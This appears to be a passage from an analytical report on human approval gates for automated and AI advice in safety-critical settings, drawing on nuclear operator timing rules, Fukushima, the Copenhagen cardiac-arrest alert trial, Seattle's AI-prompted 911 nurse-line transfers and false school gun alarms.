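Some protective actions do not require operator approval. If instruments detect that a reactor is leaving its safe range, the protection system shuts it down automatically by inserting the control rods, which stop the chain reaction within seconds. Operators can also trigger a shutdown themselves.

The case for automatic shutdown resembles the case for letting a dispatcher send an ambulance without review. An unnecessary shutdown costs the company electricity sales and puts some strain on the plant, whereas a missed one could destroy the core. The action is also simple enough to specify in advance, so a reviewer would add delay and very little judgment. After shutdown, the fuel keeps producing heat and needs cooling for days, and the right way to cool a damaged plant depends on what still works. The rules still require a licensed person for those decisions.

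The newer rules also allow automated systems to refuse unsafe demands. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, some plants may raise and lower their output to follow demand on the grid if at least one safeguard can immediately refuse a demand that threatens safe operation. That safeguard can be a licensed operator, an automatic protection system or an automated control system. So the law doesn't treat human approval as necessary for a refusal that must come quickly and errs on the safe side.

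### Deciding whether a person has time

Many actions fall between automatic shutdown and the senior operator's judgment, and either a person or a machine could perform them. The industry has a standard for sorting them, ANSI/ANS-58.8. The abstract of its 1994 edition (reproduced by GlobalSpec) describes criteria for deciding whether an operator may carry out a safety action or it must be automatic. *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions*, a conference paper on the 1984 edition, explains that the time criteria included deliberately conservative margins. The current edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), covers how to calculate, validate and track the time manual actions need.

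The method is easiest to follow in the NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007), a guide for judging what operators do outside the control room after a fire. It starts with two quantities. The time available runs from the first cue that an action is needed to the moment when harm occurs without it. The time required has two parts: diagnosis, which includes making the decision to act, and implementation, which includes fetching tools, walking to the equipment, doing the work and checking that it had the intended effect. What remains is the margin:

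margin = time available − (diagnosis time + implementation time)

A positive margin makes an action feasible, but the action must also be reliable, meaning that different crews can repeat it with a high success rate under varying conditions. An action that a crew completes only once in three attempts is feasible but not reliable. The margin therefore has to be large enough to cover whatever a drill leaves out, such as a locked door, a stiff valve, smoke, a colleague on the far side of the plant, or differences in how people react to real danger.

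In 2004, a panel of experts suggested a margin of twice the time a task takes in a drill, so a 20-minute task would need 40 minutes available. The panel was helping with a regulation that the NRC later abandoned, and the guide includes the figure as an illustration, not a requirement.

The guide is stricter about the drills. The plant should pick the crew at random, not only from those who trained most recently. Nobody should lay out the tools beforehand. People assigned to these actions should not also be fighting the fire or running the control room. The plant should time every step, including the diagnosis. If the crew can't finish in time, the plant has to change the procedure, add staff, justify a more realistic estimate of the time available, or protect the equipment in some other way.

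Because diagnosis includes the decision to act, this kind of drill comes very close to measuring gate delay. Under the guide, the instruments in the drill should show what they would show in a real fire, so the crew practises acting quickly on good information. The drill doesn't produce a catch rate, because nobody gives the crew a wrong recommendation to see whether they refuse it.

The NRC was similarly cautious about relying on operators as a backup in its analyses of failures in plant protection systems. In a 2014 notice, it reported that it had revised draft guidance after commenters asked for more help with uncertainty in the time available and the time required. But it refused to extend the guidance to actions outside the main control room or outside the emergency operating procedures.

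### A worked example from Peach Bottom

Exelon, the owner of the two-reactor Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, wanted to rely on operators' actions in certain fires instead of installing the fire separation that the rules require. It requested approval for 31 such actions, then withdrew 14 that it no longer needed. The NRC approved the remaining 17 in *Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station, Unit Nos. 2 and 3* (2011).

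The table gives five of them. The time required includes a standard 30 minutes for diagnosis, except for action CC. The last column is calculated by subtraction.

| Action | Where the fire starts | Time required (minutes) | Time allowed (minutes) | Margin (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y | Turbine building | 45 | 120 | 75 |
| T | Emergency diesel generator room | 39 | 60 | 21 |
| CC | Unit 3 motor-generator set room | 12 | 25 | 13 |
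| X | Turbine building | 54 | 60 | 6 |
| U | Turbine building | 56 | 60 | 4 |

Action U takes 26 minutes to carry out. If the crew needs the full half hour to work out what is happening, there are four minutes to spare. An approval that added five minutes would make the action too late.

Doubling the 26 minutes of work gives 52, which is within the 60-minute limit, but the panel's factor of two applied to diagnosis as well. Diagnosis and work together could therefore take no more than 30 minutes before doubling, so the crew would have only four minutes to diagnose the fire.

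The NRC acknowledged that the margin for a few actions was 20% or less but still judged all 17 reliable. Its reasons were that it had used the most pessimistic figures, including the whole diagnosis period, and that operators would need these actions only if the plant's other fire protection had failed. This reasoning is fair for a fallback but would be weak for a step that every emergency call had to pass through.

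Action CC is one of the plant's "prompt" actions, which must be completed within 30 minutes or less. Its required time doesn't include diagnosis, and adding the standard 30 minutes for that would bring it to 42 minutes, well over the limit. Peach Bottom's fire guides list the prompt actions at the front, by fire area, so operators can start the task once they know where the fire is. In effect, the plant has already decided what they should do. Emergency services could also approve some categories of action in advance, where the advice is both urgent and predictable, and keep live review for cases that don't fit.

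### Fukushima Daiichi: waiting for permission and waiting for a valve

The NRC issued the Peach Bottom exemption on 30 March 2011, nineteen days after the accident at Fukushima Daiichi began. That accident, which involved no AI, is the best-known case of people seeking approval while a reactor was failing.

When the earthquake struck on 11 March, the three running reactors shut down automatically. The tsunami then knocked out most of the plant's power, which disabled normal cooling. Pressure in Unit 1's containment, the sealed structure around the reactor, rose beyond its design limit. Venting would relieve the pressure but release radioactive gas.

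The plant manager, Masao Yoshida, ordered preparations for venting shortly after midnight, and the government agreed at about 1:30 a.m. The pressure did not fall until about 2:30 p.m., some thirteen hours after the government agreed. A hydrogen explosion wrecked the reactor building about an hour later.

Getting permission took roughly an hour and a half, but staff were preparing during that time, so the approvals may have added little or no delay. The crew did not set out for the valves until about nine in the morning, after hearing that people living nearby had left. This wait was for public safety, and it overlapped with hours of preparation in a dark, damaged plant. Workers spent most of the last five and a half hours trying to open the valves, at first by hand because there was no power. One team got its valve partly open, another turned back because the radiation was too strong, and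 the plant eventually brought in a portable compressor.

A faster approver would therefore have made little difference to Unit 1's venting. A time analysis like the NRC's might have helped, because it would have covered beforehand how long it takes to open those valves without electricity and whether anyone could reach them.

The second episode is much more clearly about authority. On the evening of 12 March, Yoshida's staff began pumping seawater into Unit 1 because they were running out of fresh water. A senior executive of TEPCO, the plant's owner, was at the prime minister's office, where officials were still discussing the risks. He phoned Yoshida and told him to stop because the prime minister had not yet approved. TEPCO's headquarters gave the same instruction. Yoshida kept the pumping going. He quietly told the man in charge of it to ignore his next order, then announced over the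 video link that injection would stop.

That was a bypass in this report's terms, and probably the right decision. The reactor needed cooling, and stopping to wait for approval had no obvious benefit. Later analyses suggest that much of the water never reached the core, so the outcome doesn't prove he was right. But it is hard to see what the remote approvers could have added, since they knew less about the reactor than he did, had set no deadline for answering, and their default was to stop cooling while they talked.

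Paragraph (y) puts that kind of decision in the control room, which is a real improvement on a phone call to the capital. The NRC's 2008 reading weakens this protection by letting unlicensed people higher in the chain of command make the decision. The deception also matters for log design. Headquarters believed that the injection had stopped, and a log built from the spoken orders would have been wrong about this crucial fact.

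### Adding AI advice

If an AI system recommended departing from the licence, the existing approval gate would apply without any new law, because paragraph (y) covers the action regardless of who or what suggested it. Letting AI operate the reactor directly would be harder to reconcile with the regulations, which bar "anyone" without an operator's licence from manipulating the controls, although the drafters presumably had people in mind.

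The proposed designs go further than the law. The wiki page *Human Authority* describes a system that queues a safety-significant action and blocks it until the operator confirms through a separate input channel. This block is mandatory in emergencies. The operator can also silence every AI agent at once, mute a single one, or hold the agents' messages in a queue until she is ready to read them.

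The message queue may be the most useful of these because it holds back the advice as well as the command, so it doesn't distract the operator during an accident. But if the AI detects something the crew has missed, the operator won't see the warning until she asks for it. A sensible version would probably show a few kinds of warning immediately.

According to the page, the human should keep the final say even if the AI is demonstrably more accurate on routine tasks, because the rare undetected error could be severe. The formula for when a gate is worthwhile partly supports this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that only one recommendation in a thousand is wrong, but that acting on it does a thousand times as much harm as a right one does good (W = 10,000, G = 10). A reviewer who catches a quarter of the errors prevents 2.5 units of harm per recommendation. If she takes five minutes, refuses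 one good recommendation in fifty and each minute of delay does 0.05 units of harm, the gate does about 0.44 units of harm and is clearly worth having. If each minute does 0.5 units of harm, as it might in a fast-moving accident, the total rises to about 2.65 and the gate does slightly more harm than good, so its value depends on the harm from delay as well as the severity of an error.

Software could also screen the advice before it reaches the senior operator. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to test AI recommendations for industrial plants. Its two test cases are a chemical reactor and a distillation column, not a nuclear plant. It gives the AI one of three levels of authority: it may only explain and advise, it may propose limited corrective actions for a person to approve (a consent gate), or it may propose actions by itself within fixed limits.

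Their central point is that a model can diagnose a problem correctly and still recommend a bad action. For example, it may correctly identify a loss of cooling but recommend a step that breaks a procedure or relies on a faulty flow meter. Designers of approval screens should worry about this, because a reviewer who sees that the diagnosis is right may check the recommendation less carefully.

Misra and colleagues therefore judge the action separately, through a series of checks, including ones on its evidence, authority and predicted physical consequences. An action that fails any one check is ineligible. Recommending that someone verify a reading, hold off or escalate counts as a valid action, and escalation is the required answer in one of the distillation-column cases.

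They also let an AI's authority shrink during an incident, for example when the evidence deteriorates, but never let it grow because the model's output indicates that the situation demands it. Paragraph (x) gives human operators the freedom that this denies to the AI. The difference seems right for now, because a senior operator who breaks the rules in an emergency is a known, licensed person who will have to explain herself afterwards.

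None of this shows how well operators review AI advice. *Human Authority* reports no trial, and Misra and colleagues state that their framework does not establish whether the human side of the arrangement works. No trial appears to have measured how long approval takes, or how often operators catch wrong AI advice, in a real nuclear emergency, and such emergencies are too rare to provide enough data. Plants could measure both in simulators. They already run timed drills with randomly chosen crews, so they could add AI recommendations, make a few of them wrong, and record which ones the senior operator refuses and how long she takes.

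## AI that listens to emergency calls: Copenhagen and Seattle

Ambulance calls are far more common than nuclear emergencies, which are too rare to show how well people review AI advice. Copenhagen and Seattle have both used software from the Danish company Corti on live calls. In Copenhagen, the software advised dispatchers to send more help, and a randomised trial found no significant improvement when dispatchers could see the advice. In Seattle, it advises dispatchers to transfer some callers to a nurse line instead of sending an ambulance. Transfers rose by about a third, but the fire department doesn't track what happens to those callers afterwards.

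### How a call becomes a prompt

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) describes the Copenhagen software, which listens while the caller and the dispatcher talk. Every second, it uses everything said so far to recalculate the probability that the patient is in cardiac arrest, meaning that the heart has stopped pumping blood. Once the probability passes a preset threshold, an alert appears prominently on the dispatcher's main screen. The dispatcher can ignore the alert, but if she follows it, her instructions are to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a physician immediately.

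With a lower threshold, the software detects more cardiac arrests and detects them earlier, but it also flags more people who have only fainted.

Seattle's software listens to every 911 medical call and messages the dispatcher when a call seems suitable for the nurse line, according to Beekman's (2026) Seattle Times investigation, *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls*. Corti trained the software on recordings of the city's calls.

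Both arrangements resemble a weak consent gate. They are weak because the dispatcher sees the advice before deciding anything, is the only reviewer, and has to judge the advice while questioning the caller. Copenhagen's system did at least record the time of every alert, including the ones dispatchers ignored.

### The Copenhagen trial

A dispatcher who recognises a cardiac arrest can tell the caller to start chest compressions before the ambulance arrives, so missing the arrest or recognising it late can be fatal. In earlier research, the same model recognised more arrests than Copenhagen's dispatchers did, with slightly more false alarms. The trial tested whether dispatchers would do better if they could see the model's alerts.

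From September 2018 to December 2019, whenever the software suspected a cardiac arrest in an eligible call, a random number generator decided whether the dispatcher would see the alert. Of 5,242 calls, 2,581 went to the group with alerts and 2,661 to the group without. A dispatcher who saw no alert couldn't tell whether the software had found nothing or the trial had hidden its warning. The researchers kept only the calls in which the Danish Cardiac Arrest Registry confirmed an arrest. They also excluded some others, such as repeat calls and calls in which someone had already started cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), which left 654 calls.

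| Measure | With alert | Without alert |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Arrests the dispatcher recognised | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time until the software suspected an arrest | 83 seconds | 80 seconds |
| Average time until the dispatcher recognised it | 103 seconds | 102 seconds |
| Calls in which the dispatcher began CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

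None of the differences between the groups was statistically significant, even though the software recognised more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did. It processed 169,049 calls during the trial and recognised 85.0% of the 1,110 confirmed arrests among them, while the dispatchers recognised 77.5%.

### Why a better detector made little difference

One reason is probably that the software mostly recognised arrests that dispatchers would have recognised anyway. Dispatchers missed 22.5% of all arrests, but only 9.5% of those the software had flagged in the trial's group without alerts. An alert could therefore make a difference in only about one confirmed arrest in ten. At that rate, dispatchers in the group with alerts would have missed about 30 arrests without them, and they missed 22. The alerts may have prevented about eight missed arrests, although chance could also explain a difference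 of that size.

The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. Blomberg and colleagues planned for 356 arrests in each group, enough to find a difference of ten percentage points, but got fewer. Since dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of arrests, even perfect recognition would have been a gain of only 9.5 points. A rough calculation from the published counts gives a range for the true effect from 1.6 points worse to 6.8 points better. Reliably detecting the observed gain of 2.6 points would take about 1,700 arrests in each group. The result makes a large benefit unlikely, but a small one is still possible and would be worthwhile in cardiac arrest.

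Late alerts don't seem to be the explanation. On average, the alert came 20 seconds before the dispatcher recognised the arrest. It may have come too late in some calls, but a 20-second lead should still have had a measurable effect. In the group without alerts, dispatchers recognised the arrest 22 seconds after the software had silently flagged it, which is almost the same interval. Dispatchers who saw the warning apparently kept asking questions until they were convinced themselves.

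Asking again whether the patient is breathing seems a sensible response to an alert, because most of the alerts were wrong. Cardiac arrests are rare even among emergency calls, so a small error rate produces many false alarms. In 10,000 calls at Copenhagen's rates, about 66 patients are in cardiac arrest. The software flags 56 of them, but it also wrongly flags 258 of the other patients (2.6%). Only 17.8% of its alerts are therefore right, whereas dispatchers were right 55.8% of the time when they suspected an arrest.

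Alert fatigue is a less likely cause, because it usually comes from seeing many alerts. The trial produced only about five a day across the whole centre, so each dispatcher presumably saw few. That may also have given them little chance to learn when to trust the alerts, especially if they never found out how the patients fared.

Blomberg and colleagues concluded that the dispatchers did not comply with the alerts and that, in hindsight, the researchers should have given the dispatchers more training. They also called for fewer false alarms. Training might help a little, but it couldn't make the alerts more accurate.

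Two weaknesses in the trial could have affected the comparison. The same dispatchers handled calls with and without alerts, so what they learned from the alerts may have improved their performance on the other calls and narrowed the difference between the groups. The servers were also too small for the workload, and the software missed a quarter of all calls, though the researchers found that the downtime was spread randomly. The trial is also old for an AI study. Current software may well recognize speech and classify calls better, so the accuracy figures are mostly of historical interest. The dispatchers' reluctance to act on a warning they couldn't verify is less likely to have changed.

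The trial doesn't show how often dispatchers caught false alerts. They sent less than the full cardiac arrest response to 35.5% of the false alerts, but that figure includes calls in which they didn't see the alert and so had no advice to reject.

### Advice that may not need approval

If every alert in the Copenhagen trial had triggered the full response, without any gate, the service would have made 1,519 extra full responses, an increase of 2.7%. It would also have responded fully to 54 arrests that dispatchers had failed to recognise, which is about 28 extra responses for each additional arrest. That ratio doesn't seem unreasonable, but whether it is worthwhile depends on how busy the vehicles are.

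Parallel review would make false alarms less wasteful, because the dispatcher could call the vehicles back after a few minutes of driving if the patient turned out to be breathing normally. If the alarm was correct, the vehicles would have left without waiting for the dispatcher to be sure.

Until responders arrive, someone has to coach the caller through chest compressions. In Copenhagen, CPR instructions began in fewer than two-thirds of the confirmed cardiac arrests. AI might do some of this coaching. UC San Diego's *AI-Powered CPR Coach Outperforms 911 Dispatchers in Guiding Bystander Resuscitation* describes ChatCPR, an open-source AI agent that gives CPR instructions. Its developers first tested popular chatbots in simulated emergencies. The chatbots averaged 90% on basic steps, such as where to press and how fast, but 70% on more advanced ones, such as letting the chest rise fully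 between compressions. The developers then built ChatCPR from dispatcher training materials and CPR guidance to fix those failures.

In a 2026 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, the team compared ChatCPR's instructions with those dispatchers gave in 12 recorded 911 calls. The AI covered 100% of the basic steps, compared with 85% for the dispatchers, and 99% of the advanced steps, compared with 63%.

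If these scores held up in practice, approving each instruction would probably do harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one instruction in a hundred is wrong, that a wrong one does as much harm as a right one does good (q = 0.01, W = G = 10), and that each minute of delay removes a tenth of a right instruction's original benefit (h = 1). Even a perfect reviewer, who catches every error and never refuses good advice, would prevent only 0.1 units of harm per instruction. She would have about six seconds to decide before the delay did more harm than her corrections prevented. The caller also needs several instructions, so the delays would add up.

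Unlike the coaching, the decision about whether a patient needs CPR is made once. A mistake means either that a patient in cardiac arrest gets no compressions or that a caller presses hard on the chest of someone whose heart is beating. A service could leave that decision to the dispatcher and have its medical director approve the coaching script in advance, just as Peach Bottom preapproved its most urgent fire actions. The dispatcher could then listen to the coaching and interrupt if something went wrong.

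The evidence for ChatCPR is thin, though. The sample was very small, at twelve calls, and the dispatchers in those calls had already started giving CPR instructions, so the comparison left out the difficult step of recognising the arrest. Because the callers were on recordings, they couldn't misunderstand the AI, argue with it or put the phone down to look for help. The checklist scored the instructions given, not the quality of chest compressions or whether the patient survived. It also rewarded close adherence to guidelines, which the developers had built ChatCPR to do, while the dispatchers were working under the stress of a real call. The researchers describe the tool as a complement to dispatchers and want real-world trials, safeguards and continued human oversight.

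### Seattle's nurse line

Seattle, by contrast, uses live prompts for 911 calls about minor problems. In February 2022, the city and its private ambulance contractor, American Medical Response, opened a nurse line for these callers. Firehouse's *Seattle 9-1-1 Callers Sometimes Get Uber, Not Ambulance* reports that dispatchers have transferred about 7,400 calls to nurses in Texas, who can suggest a clinic or self-care, order an ambulance, or sometimes send a ride-share car.

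The fire department signed a data-sharing agreement with Corti in 2019 and at first used its AI only to audit how staff had handled completed calls. In December 2023, the department switched on live prompts to help dispatchers identify callers for the nurse line more consistently.

Chris Lombard, an assistant fire chief, told Beekman that the department had taken a conservative approach. His claim has some merit, because callers with minor complaints are less likely to be dying than callers in general. But the AI's mistakes can leave a patient without an ambulance, whereas a false alarm in Copenhagen sent an unneeded vehicle. Software like this would count as high-risk in the EU.

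The public learned of the prompts in June 2026. The department had confirmed them only in late May, two months after the newspaper began asking. It had not told callers or put a notice on its website, and the city had not assessed the software under its surveillance ordinance, which requires a review of some technologies that observe or analyse people. The Urbanist had earlier listed Corti among the city's completed AI pilots, but described it as a tool for analysing the audio of non-emergency calls.

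In 2019, a city technology officer had already warned the fire department that AI could worsen bias by race and gender in life-or-death decisions. The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026), a reprint of a Seattle Times story from November, reports that she recommended ways to reduce the risk, including a plan to share details with the public, and that her recommendations "apparently went almost nowhere". Her memo also mentioned accents and disabilities, according to FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026), and experts have called on the city to suspend the prompts until it completes a public evaluation.

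Accents can affect the approval gate as well as the software. If the AI misunderstands a caller with an unfamiliar accent, the dispatcher may catch the error because she can also hear him. But she may have trouble with the same accent. Her review would then be least reliable for the callers about whom the advice is most often wrong, and the average share of errors caught across the city would hide the problem.

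### What the dispatcher's authority achieves

The department's main defence is that people make the decisions. Lombard said dispatchers have "the ultimate authority" and face no penalty for ignoring prompts. Fire Chief Harold Scoggins told the city council in September that the final decision belongs to dispatchers, KIRO 7 reported.

The lack of penalties counts in the gate's favour, but dispatchers can still feel pressure from other sources. Scoggins also told the council that the department has a limited number of units and a rapidly growing number of calls, and that it introduced the tool to help with this. A dispatcher who knows that few ambulances are left may feel pressure to transfer a call even if no manager tells her to.

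The prompts do seem to have affected decisions. In a 2024 Corti press release, the fire department's medical director, Michael Sayre, credited the technology with a 50% increase in calls sent to the nurse line. The department told Beekman in 2026 that the real figure was 32%. That figure comes from a comparison over time, without a control group like Copenhagen's, so other changes could account for some of the rise.

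If the software did cause most of the 32% change, dispatchers responded to Seattle's prompts much more than Copenhagen's dispatchers responded to cardiac arrest alerts. The figure is compatible with several explanations. Transferring a caller may relieve a busy dispatcher of work, while responding to an arrest alert means committing scarce vehicles. Automation bias could also contribute. Dispatchers may also have been overlooking callers suited to the nurse line, which is the problem the department wanted to solve.

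Sayre had hoped the prompts would lead dispatchers to use the nurse line at similar rates, but he said in 2025 that this hadn't happened. If everyone accepted every prompt, their rates should have moved closer together, so the remaining differences are weak evidence that at least some dispatchers use their own judgment. The differences also mean that whether a caller gets an ambulance may still depend on who answers the phone. Even so, Sayre said the work had "validated that this AI system can work" and that the next step was to use it on more serious calls.

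### What happens after a wrong transfer

The nurse who takes a transferred call assesses the caller again and can still order an ambulance. This second check could correct many of the dispatcher's mistakes, but it is slow because the usual response standards don't apply to ambulances that the nurse line orders.

Pamela Hogan's case shows how slow an ambulance can be after a transfer to the nurse line. She called 911 in 2022 with knee pain so severe that she couldn't stand, and the dispatcher transferred her to the nurse line, which ordered an ambulance. She waited more than ten hours for it, never got care, and was later found dead in her apartment. Her estate is suing. EMS1 notes that it isn't clear whether the wait caused her death, and AI had no part in the transfer, because the live prompts began more than a year later. But the arrangements that allowed her wait were still in place when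 the software began suggesting transfers. Beekman reported that Seattle was no longer limiting these waits, tracking them or penalising the contractor for long ones.

The harm of a wrong transfer, W in the formula, depends heavily on how quickly the nurse line can get an ambulance to someone who needs one. If a nurse could have one at the door in ten minutes, most mistakes would do fairly little harm, but when the wait can last all day, the dispatcher has to catch nearly every error. The city could therefore make the prompts safer by enforcing a time limit for these ambulances, without changing the software or the dispatcher's role.

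### Why the gate needs outcome data

At the September hearing, Scoggins acknowledged that the department doesn't track calls after it transfers them. Lombard had already said it had no figures to share on whether the AI was improving outcomes. Without such figures, nobody can calculate the gate's catch rate.

Suppose that the software suggests 1,000 transfers. Dispatchers accept 900 and refuse 100. They send ambulances to the 100 callers whose transfers they refused, and the crews find that eight of them urgently needed one. The dispatchers have therefore caught eight wrong prompts. The catch rate depends on how many of the other 900 callers also urgently needed an ambulance:

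| Transferred callers who urgently needed an ambulance | Wrong prompts in total | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 80% |
| 24 | 32 | 25% |
| 72 | 80 | 10% |

These invented numbers illustrate a real problem. The department's records would look the same in all three cases, because the cases differ only in the callers who have left its system. The software's error rate depends on the same missing number.

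When the AI advises sending an ambulance, the crew can check that advice by examining the patient. But if it advises against sending one, the department sees the patient only if the dispatcher rejects the advice or the patient calls again. The department therefore learns about the errors that dispatchers caught but few of the ones they missed, and could easily overestimate how well the approval gate works.

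To measure the catch rate, the city would have to check transferred callers' hospital records, repeat 911 calls, ambulance waits and death records. It should define a wrong transfer beforehand, and clinicians should judge the cases without knowing whether the AI had suggested a transfer. If they reviewed a sample instead of every call, it would have to be large. In the table's first row, a random sample of 100 of the 900 transferred callers would miss both wrong transfers about four times in five.

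Seattle could also hide a random half of the prompts, as Copenhagen did. Comparing calls where dispatchers saw the prompt with calls where it was hidden would show whether the prompts make dispatchers transfer more people, and whether those extra people come to harm. The city currently has neither comparison.

Seattle officials are considering tracking ambulance waits, and the University of Washington is evaluating the AI, according to FireRescue1's *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* (2026). Tracking waits would be an improvement, but it would show only how long patients waited, not whether a dispatcher should have transferred them. In November, NewsBreak's *Experts urge review of AI* reported that the evaluation had no published results or timeline and that the mayor's office had promised an update on the city's AI in early 2027. The NewsBreak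 page is an AI-assisted summary, so it is weak evidence.

Sayre, who wants to extend the prompts, is also a co-author of the Copenhagen trial, which lists him as a member of the university's emergency medicine department. It is somewhat reassuring that the trial openly reported a disappointing result, but an evaluation by people with no role in the Seattle programme would still be more convincing.

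Meanwhile, the city has examined in detail a much less dangerous use of Corti's technology. The Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) covers a pilot in which an app transcribes conversations between ambulance crews and patients. Crews must tell patients about the app, and patients can decline. A crew member corrects the transcript, and a language model then extracts the medical details. The crew member checks those details and copies them into the patient's record by hand. This is a structural consent gate because the app has no connection to the records system. It is odd that the note-taking app has a stricter gate than the software that suggests who should go without an ambulance, although a wrong blood pressure reading in a record can also hurt someone.

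### How far AI has spread in call centres

The available counts of centres using AI come mostly from vendors and concern non-emergency lines, so they don't show how many centres use AI on emergency calls. Aurelian, a Seattle company, sells a voice assistant called Ava that answers calls about things like noise and fireworks. Its chief executive says about 40% of departments in Washington state use it, according to KIRO 7's *Snohomish County using AI to help dispatchers with 911 calls*. CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls* reports that the company serves more than 60 agencies covering over 15 million people.

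Snohomish County, north of Seattle, is now helping Aurelian test a second product on real 911 calls. The software logs notes and addresses and offers dispatchers reference questions, but the county says it doesn't tell them what to ask. Dispatchers therefore have less to approve than with Seattle's prompts, though the reference questions can still influence which questions they think of.

Non-emergency lines may be riskier than their name suggests because people sometimes call them in a real emergency. Ava transfers a call to a human dispatcher if it identifies an emergency or the caller asks for a person. If neither happens, no dispatcher reviews Ava's decision during the call. In Lake County, Indiana, a staff member checks Ava's work, which could reveal missed emergencies if that person also listens to calls that Ava treated as routine.

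## Gun, gunshot and wildfire alarms checked by a person before responders are sent

In Copenhagen, a false alarm sent an ambulance to someone who didn't need it. A false gun alarm can send armed police to an unarmed person, and a frightened teenager who runs from them could be shot. Sending help is therefore no longer the safe option, so several alarm systems have a person review each alarm first. Software classifies what a camera or microphone picks up as a gun, a gunshot or smoke, and a reviewer confirms or dismisses the alarm within seconds or minutes. Responders are supposed to leave only if the reviewer confirms it, which makes this a consent gate. The evidence covers automated detection in real use, but most of it comes from incidents, audits and company statements, with very few controlled studies.

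### Kenwood High School: a cancelled alert and an armed response

On 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen and three other students were waiting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, for a ride home after football practice. Allen was holding a bag of Doritos. The county's schools use Omnilert software to search security-camera footage for guns, and it flagged the bag as a possible gun.

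After a Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips for a gun, Omnilert's monitoring staff reviewed an image and forwarded it because it "closely resembled a gun being held", a spokesperson said in The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*. The school system's safety officials then reviewed the image and cancelled the alert, but police came anyway.

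| Time | What happened | Who knew what |
|---|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the alert to 15 people, five in the school system and ten in the police department | Omnilert's staff believe the object looks like a gun |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police sergeant review the alert and cancel it | All three know there is no threat, and the system sends a cancellation notice to the original recipients |
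| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours | The principal has not noticed the cancellation |
| 7:21 | The police dispatch officers | The precinct has a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives | The responding officers have not seen the cancellation |

Most of the event times come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update*, a joint statement with the county police. The dispatch time comes from the lawsuit the students filed in November 2026, as described in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*. Maryland's inspector general for education counted the recipients in a report that The Baltimore Banner covered. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag* puts the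 cancellation after the police search, but the official timeline and the lawsuit both put it before.

The school system's reviewers therefore had the right answer 17 minutes before the police arrived. According to the complaint, as reported in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026), eight officers ran towards the boys, several with guns drawn, and handcuffed and searched all four. One officer thanked them for not running away, saying that doing so "would have been a real problem". No court has ruled on these allegations.

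The principal had received the alert as a text message. She followed its link to the video, paused it and enlarged the image. The inspector general found that zooming in this way on a phone could make someone overlook the cancellation text. She told investigators that she tried to reach the safety staff, and that she noticed the cancellation only after the police told her they had cleared the grounds. The students' lawyer says she overrode the cancellation. If her account is right, she bypassed the approval gate without knowing that anyone had made a decision there.

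It isn't clear that she knew whose decision it was, either. Under the district's procedure, only its Department of School Safety can validate or cancel an alert, and principals are notified just to keep them informed. But the district's spokesperson first said that the principal had followed protocol, and clarified later that week that administrators are expected to work with the central security staff. The inspector general couldn't verify that principals had received the in-person training the district described, because nobody produced attendance records.

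The police response is harder to explain. Ten people in the department had received the alert, one of them had helped to cancel it, and Omnilert says that everyone who received it was notified of the cancellation. The precinct still sent officers. By then the software alert had become a report from a school principal, passed on by a police officer, and it probably sounded more trustworthy at each step even though nobody had added any evidence. The complaint also alleges that the responding officers had the picture and didn't look at it before drawing their guns, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*.

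A gate that could have prevented this is hard to design, because nobody would want software that stops a principal from phoning the police when she thinks she sees a gun. But the rejection could have stayed attached to the alert. The page she opened could have shown "cancelled at 7:06" across the picture, and the precinct could have checked the alert's status before sending anyone. Omnilert said in its response to the lawsuit that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". That rule is sensible, but a separate text message is a weak way to enforce it.

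The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, have everyone view them in the same app instead of by text, and train staff and police twice a year. The week after the incident, the district and police had announced reminders and training, which depend on a worried person remembering the instructions at the right moment. The inspector general also found that the school system loses control over alert notifications once the police are involved, according to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, so even a well-trained safety office might be unable to withdraw an alarm.

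The four students are Black, and Allen's family believes that racial bias played a part. The inspector general found none, reasoning that the software considers objects, not race. That reasoning is incomplete, because software with no information about race can still make more mistakes about people with darker skin. Checking for this would require comparing false alarm rates between groups of students. Allen's grandfather has also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students, which testing the software could not answer.

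### The clarinet in Florida

Seven weeks later, on 9 December 2025, Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, went into lockdown after its detection system mistook a clarinet for a gun. The school uses a similar product from ZeroEyes, whose employees check each detection before the company alerts anyone. This time they let the false alarm through.

The student whose clarinet was mistaken for a gun was wearing camouflage and a tactical vest for a themed dress-up day and holding the instrument like a shouldered rifle, according to the police report described in WKMG News 6's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet, put a Seminole County* (2025). An officer searched classrooms and found nobody. Dispatchers then looked at the image more closely and told him that the rifle might be a band instrument. He found the student in the band room, where children were hiding. The Washington Post's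 *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025) reports that the police took no further action.

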